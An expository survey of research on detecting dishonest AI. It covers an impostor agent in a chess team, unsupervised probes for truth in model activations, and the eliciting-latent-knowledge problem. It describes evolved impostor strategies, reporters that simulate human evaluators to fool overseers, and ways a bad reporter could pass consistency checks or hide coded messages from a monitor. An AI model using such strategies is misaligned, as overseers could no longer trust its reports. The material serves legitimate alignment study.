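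A seed is useful only if it is honest and the attacker has few links to honest users. If many honest users trust the attacker by mistake, trust from the seed flows to the fake users as well.

### An impostor on a chess team

In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested whether AI agents could cope with a dishonest teammate. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against a version of the chess engine Stockfish limited to the level of a strong human player. On each turn, Stockfish proposed four moves of varying quality without revealing which was best. Each agent analyzed one move, read the others' analyses, made a recommendation and voted.

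In some games, one agent was an impostor that privately worked out which moves were good and then argued for a weak one. The researchers used an evolutionary search to develop impostor strategies that did more damage and were harder to detect. They measured the results by Stockfish's evaluation of the final position in hundredths of a pawn, where positive numbers favor the team. An agent playing alone had a median of 0 over 20 games. The teams had these medians, also over 20 games each:

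| Team | No impostor | Evolved impostor |
|---|---|---|
| No warning or detector | +198 | −284.5 |
| Warned that there might be an impostor | +46.5 | +145 |
| Shown a detector's report before voting | +93 | +30.5 |
| Warned and shown the report | +33 | +31.5 |
| Detector silently expels suspects | not tested | +262 |

Three of the four agents were honest, but they let the impostor change their votes. The theory that a simple majority vote is safe when most sources are honest assumes that those sources keep reporting what they know. Deception lowered the median more than incompetence did. Replacing one agent with a weak but honest player lowered it only to +91, while even an early version of the impostor lowered it to −116.

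Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the agents ran on, missed 61% of impostors when it judged complete transcripts, mainly because it cleared any agent that seemed to argue sincerely for a plausible move. About 30% of its accusations were false. Warned agents accused honest teammates, and sometimes themselves, when there was no impostor. The warning still helped considerably when there was one, more than the detector's report did. The main argument against letting teams police themselves is therefore that it harms teams with no impostor.

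The detector was a separate language model with 3 billion parameters that took no part in the discussion. It estimated the probability that each agent was the impostor. Showing these estimates to the team improved the median by 315 points when there was an impostor. In teams without an impostor, the detector almost always gave every agent a probability of 0%, which some agents took to mean that their teammates were good at chess. Honest agents who had recommended the best move against the majority then gave in 85% of the time, compared with 31% when the team did not see the estimates.

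Expulsion worked better because one detection removed an agent for the rest of the game. The detector flagged the evolved impostor on only 34% of its turns, but it expelled the impostor in 89% of games and expelled only one honest agent in total. The comparison with the other teams is not exact because the same agent was the impostor throughout in the expulsion games, while a randomly chosen agent took the role each turn in the others.

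The detector relied on transcripts in which the researchers had labeled the impostors. Such labels go out of date as impostors adapt. A simple detector based on pairs of words had an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed impostors and false alarms, of 0.99 on early strategies and 0.02 on later ones. The 3-billion-parameter detector adapted better. With new labeled examples from ten impostors and ten honest agents, its F1 score on an unfamiliar strategy rose by an average of 0.19, and it improved on 43 of 62 strategies. The researchers could label these examples with certainty because they had planted the impostors themselves. An overseer facing a real impostor would first have to establish by other means which agents had lied.

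## Searching a model's activations for truth without labels

An overseer who can inspect a model's internal workings has evidence besides the model's answers. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Later layers use these numbers to predict what comes next. If the activations also represent whether a statement is true, the overseer might be able to use them to tell whether it is true, even when the model outputs something false.

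The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers normally train probes on statements they know to be true or false. For questions nobody can grade, they need some other way to recognize truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed to recognize truth by a logical property, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.

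The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This step is called normalization. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training adjusts its weights to minimize the average, over all questions, of

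loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term, for consistency, is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term, for confidence, requires one of the probabilities to be close to zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if both are 0.5. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85, which counts as "yes" because it is above 0.5.

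Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying reviews and completing stories. Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with absurd answers to other questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But starting it with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

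### Two probes with opposite answers

Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ changes neither the consistency term, which equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², nor the smaller of the two numbers. The loss therefore stays the same, but an answer of 0.85 becomes 0.15, and every "yes" becomes a "no". If the probe is perfectly consistent, reversing the signs of its weights and constant term produces exactly this exchange. So for any probe that is always right, there is another with the same loss that is always wrong.

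In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy of both versions and reported the higher one, so they used the correct answers to choose the sign. They also suggest a way to choose it without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false too. The side where the probe puts the joint statement is therefore the false side. This method relies on the meaning of "and", because swapping true and false throughout would preserve the rules of logic only if "and" and "or" were also swapped.

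### A probe for any feature

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems showing that the ambiguity goes far beyond the sign. The first concerns any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a question begins with "Is". Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not, and consider a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. No probe can achieve a lower loss, including one that tracks the truth.

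The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any feature, it constructs another probe with the same loss whose answers match the feature. The new probe keeps the first probe's outputs on questions where the first probe's answer already matches, and replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on the rest. The theorem uses a corrected loss because the original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The corrected term is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

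The table applies both constructions to four questions. Each pair of numbers gives p⁺ and p⁻.

| Question | Correct answer | Perfect probe for "begins with Is" | Imperfect probe for truth | The same probe after reversing the first and third questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | yes | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| Is the Moon a star? | no | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.1 |
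| Are whales fish? | no | 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.8 |

The imperfect probe answers all four questions correctly. After the reversal, its answers depend only on the first word, and half of them are wrong. The corrected loss is 0.02 on every question in both cases.

The construction works because the loss has a separate term for each question, so reversing the answer to one question doesn't change the terms for the others. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the 2ⁿ possible answer keys for n questions, and neither do the votes of judges whose errors may be correlated in any way.

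The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they are linear or that training would find them. The result of training depends on how the model represents the questions, the wording of the prompt and the probe's initial weights.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether training finds the wrong feature in practice. In the first experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to tell positive reviews from negative. They ended half of the prompts, chosen at random, with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, and these differed from the probes that separated the words less well only in their random starting weights.

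Real datasets rarely contain such a feature, so the second experiment used a character's opinion. Each prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, but the researchers had chosen her opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This does not prove that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs because, as the researchers note, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

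The third experiment only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did relatively well on other topics. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, stayed accurate in this experiment. When Alice's opinion was stated explicitly, they followed it reliably only if the prompt repeated it several times.

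Requiring probes to satisfy more rules of logic would probably eliminate features like "Banana", which needn't follow those rules. But it might not eliminate Alice's beliefs, which can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what they write. A probe that found the beliefs of a typical human evaluator would be a human simulator and would repeat the evaluator's mistakes.

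### Whether truth is the most salient feature

Burns and colleagues had another reason to expect their method to work. Even if many features satisfy the loss, truth may be the most salient one, meaning it affects the activations most, because the two texts in a contrast pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false. In their tests, CCS often did well with little data, sometimes with a single contrast pair. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS.

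The PCA result suggests that truth was salient in those datasets. But PCA ignores consistency, so the result also suggests that the consistency term added little. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. Their experiments with Alice show how easily another feature can become more salient. Ordinary changes of wording can also have this effect. On questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate, especially those from PCA. An overseer without labels cannot tell which wording works best.

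Burns also suggested that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. The method in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) might help. It reformulates CCS as a linear algebra problem and extends it to several features at once, such as truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Whether it is short or long, picking the right feature requires outside information, as choosing among the four accounts of the dam did.

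### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score on a whole dataset, where

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each example's label from all the other examples and their labels. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the labels in this way, and it is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model has learned. A contradiction occurs, for example, if two different answers to a math problem are both labeled "true". α sets the balance between the two terms.

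The search usually starts from eight examples with random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T). T shrinks over time, so the search accepts many changes that lower the score at first and few later.

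Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels they had obtained:

| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better of two responses (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced labels) |

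ICM also worked on a task that people do badly. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, and training on correct labels reached 80.5%. The researchers also used ICM labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on human labels, doing better in chat and safety and worse in math and coding.

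Logical consistency explains only part of this success. Without it, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability more important. Their example uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Labeling the reversed claims true and the original two false is logically consistent, and so is the opposite. But the model assigns a higher probability to the first labeling, because it has learned from human text what "harmless" and "true" mean.

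This knowledge anchors the sign. It was strong enough that accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong. In the math problems, the logical rule also anchors the sign. If a problem has three different proposed answers, at most one can be true, so reversing the labels "true, false, false" breaks the rule by marking two answers as true.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the supervision in such methods comes from the pretrained model. It proves that a related method, which also uses N labeled examples, has an accuracy of at least 1 − √(C/N) with high probability, where C is smaller when the correct answers are more predictable to the model. This bound guarantees nothing without labels, and the paper offers only a conjecture about when the purely unsupervised version works.

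ICM fails if the target concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that some of ICM's success may also have simpler causes. Prompts with a few randomly labeled examples closed 53–93% of the gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labeled ones. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, after making them consistent, closed 83–100%. When they tried to reproduce ICM on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and an overseer without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

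Shrivastava and colleagues also found that ground truth had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule required the model to label all four true or all four false. A model that could identify one of them as false could therefore label the other three correctly without any information about them.

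### Three harder tests

The datasets in these studies suited unsupervised methods because they contained similar numbers of true and false examples, every example had a correct label, and no known feature was more salient than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack these advantages and tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

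The first challenge was a salient feature other than truth. The models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem after reading that a professor favored one of them, chosen at random. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers also tested the methods on political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost all methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by factual accuracy.

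The second challenge was imbalanced data. An overseer looking for malicious code, for example, may have thousands of harmless programs and few or no malicious ones. Normalization makes this a problem for CCS and PCA, because subtracting the averages makes the difference between a probe's scores for the two texts in a pair average zero over the training set. The probe therefore can't classify every training example as true, even if they all are, and has to divide them by some other feature. As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse after training only on correct math solutions. But they did as well as usual, or better, after training only on incorrect ones, which surprised the researchers.

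A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malware. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75.

The third challenge was questions without a correct answer. The researchers mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which should get scores midway between true and false, and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the math solutions. Ideally this share would be close to 100%, and it is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes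 for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that one prompting method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some track the truth. On the political statements, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning. But these ensembles failed a similar test on online comments, where they mostly detected toxicity instead of the intended target, sexual content. Weighting the probes by how well they agree with the group has the same weakness as a majority vote among judges who share errors.

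The other remedy was to add labels from an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. With the larger model, a probe trained only on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the computer commands. The imbalance did not affect this probe because it was not trained on the imbalanced data. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, compared with 0.75 for CCS trained on balanced commands. Training on the easy labels and the CCS loss together sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three challenges.

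The researchers could see these failures only because they had the correct labels. In real use, the overseer would see a confident probe with a low loss. The tests also did not include a model that deliberately interferes with the probe, which would make failures even harder to detect.

### What labels can fix

As with a panel of judges, a single labeled example is usually enough to fix the sign. If one version of a probe is right 90% of the time, an overseer who uses one random label will select that version with probability 90%, and one who uses the majority of three labels will do so with probability 97%. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used the test labels to fix the sign, so their results assume that the overseer has already done so.

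One label does little to show which feature the probe has found. A probe for Alice's random opinions matches the label half the time, and when it doesn't, the same probe with its answers flipped does. More labels would expose such a probe. On 20 labeled questions, a probe for an unrelated feature gets at least 18 right only about once in 2,500 tries, even if its answers are flipped whenever that improves the score.

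A feature that usually coincides with the truth is harder to rule out. Labels on easy tasks rule out only the features that differ from the truth on those tasks. For example, a probe for political leaning should fail to identify the larger of two numbers, because political leaning has nothing to do with it. But a probe for human evaluators' beliefs would pass, because the evaluators know which number is larger.

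Labels on hard tasks can favor the wrong probe if they come from the same evaluators. Suppose the evaluators are mistaken about 2% of the hard questions. A perfect probe for their beliefs would agree with all their labels, while a perfect probe for the truth would agree with only 98%. Collecting more labels from them would only make the overseer more confident in the wrong probe. To tell the two apart, the overseer needs the correct answers to some of the questions the evaluators get wrong.

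## Training a model to report what it knows

An overseer can train a model to answer questions about what it has worked out, instead of searching its activations for the truth. The aim is to obtain the model's latent knowledge, which is what it represents about the world that the overseer can't observe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment to show how such training could produce a model that only tells people what they would have believed anyway.

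### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so its developers train a predictor, a network that takes a plan and the vault camera's footage so far and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people.

A video can look good even though the diamond is gone, for example if a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and displays the room with the diamond still in it. To predict that video, the predictor presumably has to represent the screen and the theft in its internal state. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second part of the network that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations so simple that people are sure of the answers.

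This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator answers with what the predictor represents as true. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

| Is the diamond in the room? | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (in training) | diamond | yes | yes |
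| Clumsy theft (in training) | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Theft behind a screen (not in training) | diamond | no | yes |

If people labeled every training situation correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator would both match all the labels. Exchanging one reporter for the other would leave every training score the same but change the answer about the hidden theft. Adding more situations of the same kind would still leave their scores equal. If people made labeling mistakes, the human simulator would score higher, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

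Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a conceivable case in which it would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible case is enough to reject the method, because they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world. In most of their cases, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables connected by probabilities, but the predictor's net is far larger.

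### Harder training questions

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer, so training rejects it. But training would not reject a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

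Another proposal is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world so that they can label harder cases, but this may not be enough even if the assistants are honest. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may discover some facts with far less computation than any form of science that people can follow. With the same amount of computation, the predictor would then have learned facts that even the best-informed people don't know, and the reporter could simulate those people. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts the videos best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case they wouldn't know how to label the videos.

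The first two proposals make the simulated person better informed but don't remove the tie, because a reporter can learn to predict the labels that any source would give.

### Penalties on the reporter

Since the two reporters give the same training answers, Christiano and colleagues also tried to separate them by how they work. The developers minimize

number of errors + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters make no errors, the one with the lower penalty wins.

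The obvious way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the size of the human simulator doesn't depend on it. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, the rule for identifying a diamond may be very long. For a large enough predictor, the penalty would favor the human simulator.

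A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator must analyze the video from scratch. But that analysis may be easy in all the training situations, and translation may be slow if the predictor is enormous. Training on problems that are hard for the human simulator doesn't necessarily help, because they may be hard for the predictor too. For example, neither could read an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the others, since a clever choice of training questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

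*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, whereas the predictor may work out where the diamond is much earlier. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore stop earlier than an honest one by answering "yes" as soon as either the diamond is certain to be safe or people are certain to think so.

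A human simulator would work with any predictor that produces videos, while a direct translator fits only one. The developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator can avoid this penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers if it isn't. The check need not add much complexity, because even a huge predictor may have a short description, such as a few physical laws that apply to every atom.

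### Consistency between answers

A human simulator's answers about a single video will always seem plausible to a person, but its answers about many videos may show strange patterns. Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. Suppose that repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory looks harmless but is a first step toward corrupting the camera's picture. When this happens, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and gives the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief, independently of any tampering. The diamond looks safe if either happens, which is about half the time. People who don't know about the memory trick give each event a probability of 1%.

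| Share of these situations | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

The diamond looks intact in about half the videos. A person would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports each in about half of those videos and almost never reports both. (Christiano and colleagues put the probability of both at 0.5% among videos in which the diamond looks safe.) Nothing in the vault explains why the two should exclude each other, so an overseer could penalize this pattern without knowing where the diamond was in any of the videos.

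But a bad reporter can also learn to look consistent. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that a person would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. Choosing the right adjustments requires information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to get that information would take a lot of computation, but a smaller model might be enough. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model and the smaller model only twice the size, using the smaller model would take almost no computation compared with direct translation.

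Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still make honesty the easier strategy. But they suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. The forecaster with a complete false model of the dam is one example. It remains uncertain whether training would find such a strategy before the direct translator. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every conceivable case at about 50%.

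### The 2022 prizes

The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, then invited proposals from the public. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary. If two worlds produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, the human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator's answers differ. The overseer could measure how much the answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, without knowing which answers are right.

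A bad reporter can satisfy this measure by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number from which a program generates seemingly random choices. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 10% chance that the diamond was gone. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the reporter uses the predictor's state to compute a number from 1 to 10 and answers "no" if the number is 1. It can keep its other answers consistent with this one by choosing a complete world that fits the video. Its answers then change with the predictor's state, but the changes have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

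Other entrants proposed rewarding variation in the reporter's answers only when it is useful. A second AI would read the answers and try to guess the predictor's state from them. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Limiting the wording and requiring consistent answers would make such codes harder to create, but might not eliminate them.

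The overseer could also penalize a reporter for sudden changes of answer between similar internal states. Suppose a thief raises the fake screen a little faster on each of ten attempts, and the camera misses it only on the tenth, when it goes up too quickly. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, yet the human simulator's answer changes from "no" to "yes". The difficulty with this penalty is that similar states may represent very different worlds. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for instance, inserting the word "not" barely alters the state but greatly changes what it represents.

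Some entrants suggested training many reporters and keeping those whose answers agree. If training favors the human simulator, most reporters will be human simulators and their answers will agree, so this method would keep them.

### Honest and truthful agents

The counterexamples defeat proposals one at a time, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves results about a whole class of training methods. If an evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, an agent that maximizes its reward will copy them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that doesn't distinguish between agents that behave optimally in training may still produce one that predicts the evaluator.

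The formal version uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what influences what. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an agent judges whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer is the evaluator. The diagram includes these variables:

- Y is whether the code is really correct.
- D is the agent's answer, which can depend only on what the agent observes.
- E is the engineer's judgment of the code.
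- U is the reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

The reward has arrows from D and E but none from Y, because the developers can't base feedback on something they don't observe. The truth affects the reward only through the engineer. There is an arrow from Y to E when the engineer can see whether the code is correct, but not when the code is too subtle for the engineer to judge.

An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it reports the agent's best guess. If o is what the agent observes and Pr_A gives the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world, the answer D = y is honest when

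Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′.

A soccer referee who relies on linesmen will sometimes make an honest call that is false, even if the linesmen are right 99% of the time. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if its observations settle the answer and it does nearly as well as possible under every change to its environment, because its best guess is then correct. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that performs this well must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty, as long as the evaluator knows which answers are true.

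### Predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, for some question in training, the evaluator's most likely judgment differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent observes:

argmax Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmax Pr(Y = y | o),

where "argmax" means the value of y with the highest probability. Their theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every agent that behaves optimally in training is dishonest. The proof is short. The reward is highest when D matches E, so the optimal answer to such a question is the engineer's likely judgment, even though the agent's best guess about the code is different.

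Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs. Twenty of them have a timing bug that the engineer overlooks 60% of the time, and the other 980 labels are correct. An honest agent that recognizes the bug matches 980 + 8 = 988 labels on average. An agent that calls those 20 programs correct matches 980 + 12 = 992. If the engineer overlooked the bug only 40% of the time, the two totals would be reversed. With two possible labels, a mistake is learnable only if the engineer makes it more than half the time on programs that the agent can recognize, so random slips don't reward dishonesty.

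The theorem concerns agents that maximize the training reward exactly. Training that also favors honest agents in some other way could tolerate a few learnable mistakes. In the penalty formula above, for example, a human simulator that copies m mistakes makes m fewer errors than the direct translator. The direct translator still scores better if the human simulator's extra penalty, multiplied by λ, exceeds m. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered the tie under perfect labels the more fundamental problem, and suggested that developers could remove or recheck the few labels that push a reporter toward simulation.

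### Perfect feedback in training

Now suppose the engineer labels all 1,000 training programs correctly. An honest agent and one that predicts the engineer's judgment both match every label. After training, both agents check 100 programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent reports bugs in all 100, and the other agent calls them all correct.

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem generalizes this example. Let S be the set of conditions available for training. The evaluator is right under every condition in S but makes learnable mistakes under some condition outside S.

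1. Consider two goals. One pays 1 for the most likely true answer, and the other pays 1 for matching the evaluator.
2. In S the evaluator is always right, so the same behavior is optimal for both goals.
3. Outside S there is a condition in which they require different answers.
4. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore behaves optimally in training and dishonestly under that condition.
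5. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that behave optimally in S, it may produce this one.

This argument has the same structure as the mispainted compass argument. The evidence is the training rewards, which are the same whichever goal the agent has.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends heavily on indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Step 5 follows almost directly from this definition, so the main step is showing that both agents are optimal in training. They claim more broadly in their summary that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce honesty. But gradient descent can have an inductive bias even when it uses only behavioral feedback, meaning that it tends to find some solutions before others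 that fit equally well. If it always found the honest agent first, it would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply.

The theorem also gives no probabilities. Suppose the developers have reason to think their training method produces an honest agent 90% of the time. A perfect training score leaves that estimate unchanged, because either agent would have achieved it. An estimate of 99.99% would be equally compatible with the theorem. To estimate the probability well, the developers need evidence about how training generalizes, such as experiments where they know the correct answers outside the training set.

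Developers can also use information other than behavior, as the penalties on complexity and computation attempt to do. The counterexamples to those penalties are conceivable cases and don't prove that every such method fails. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) shows that supervisors with limited resources who see only text can't distinguish honest systems from ones that make up plausible answers. It proposes that systems also export signals that ordinary training doesn't let them control independently. But access to a model's internals isn't automatically enough. The Alignment Research Center rejected proposals to recognize a human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behavior, because a scrambled version could give the same answers without any visible resemblance.

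A third option is to extend S. The developers could plant subtle bugs in some programs, hide them from the engineer and reward the agent for finding them. This rules out an agent that predicts what the engineer would say, but not one that predicts what an engineer who knew about those kinds of bug would say. The theorem then applies again, with the better-informed engineer as the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where their concepts differ.

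### Early evidence from quirky models

An early experiment tested which of two tied solutions training finds. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one task, the models checked sums, and for Bob they had to call a sum true only if its first digit was one too high.

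The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. On those questions, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to detect either. The researchers tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the two differ. The best kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.79 (guessing scores 0.5). Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on Alice's questions, so the best method closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the researchers switched from Alice to Bob without making the questions harder, it closed 89% of the gap.

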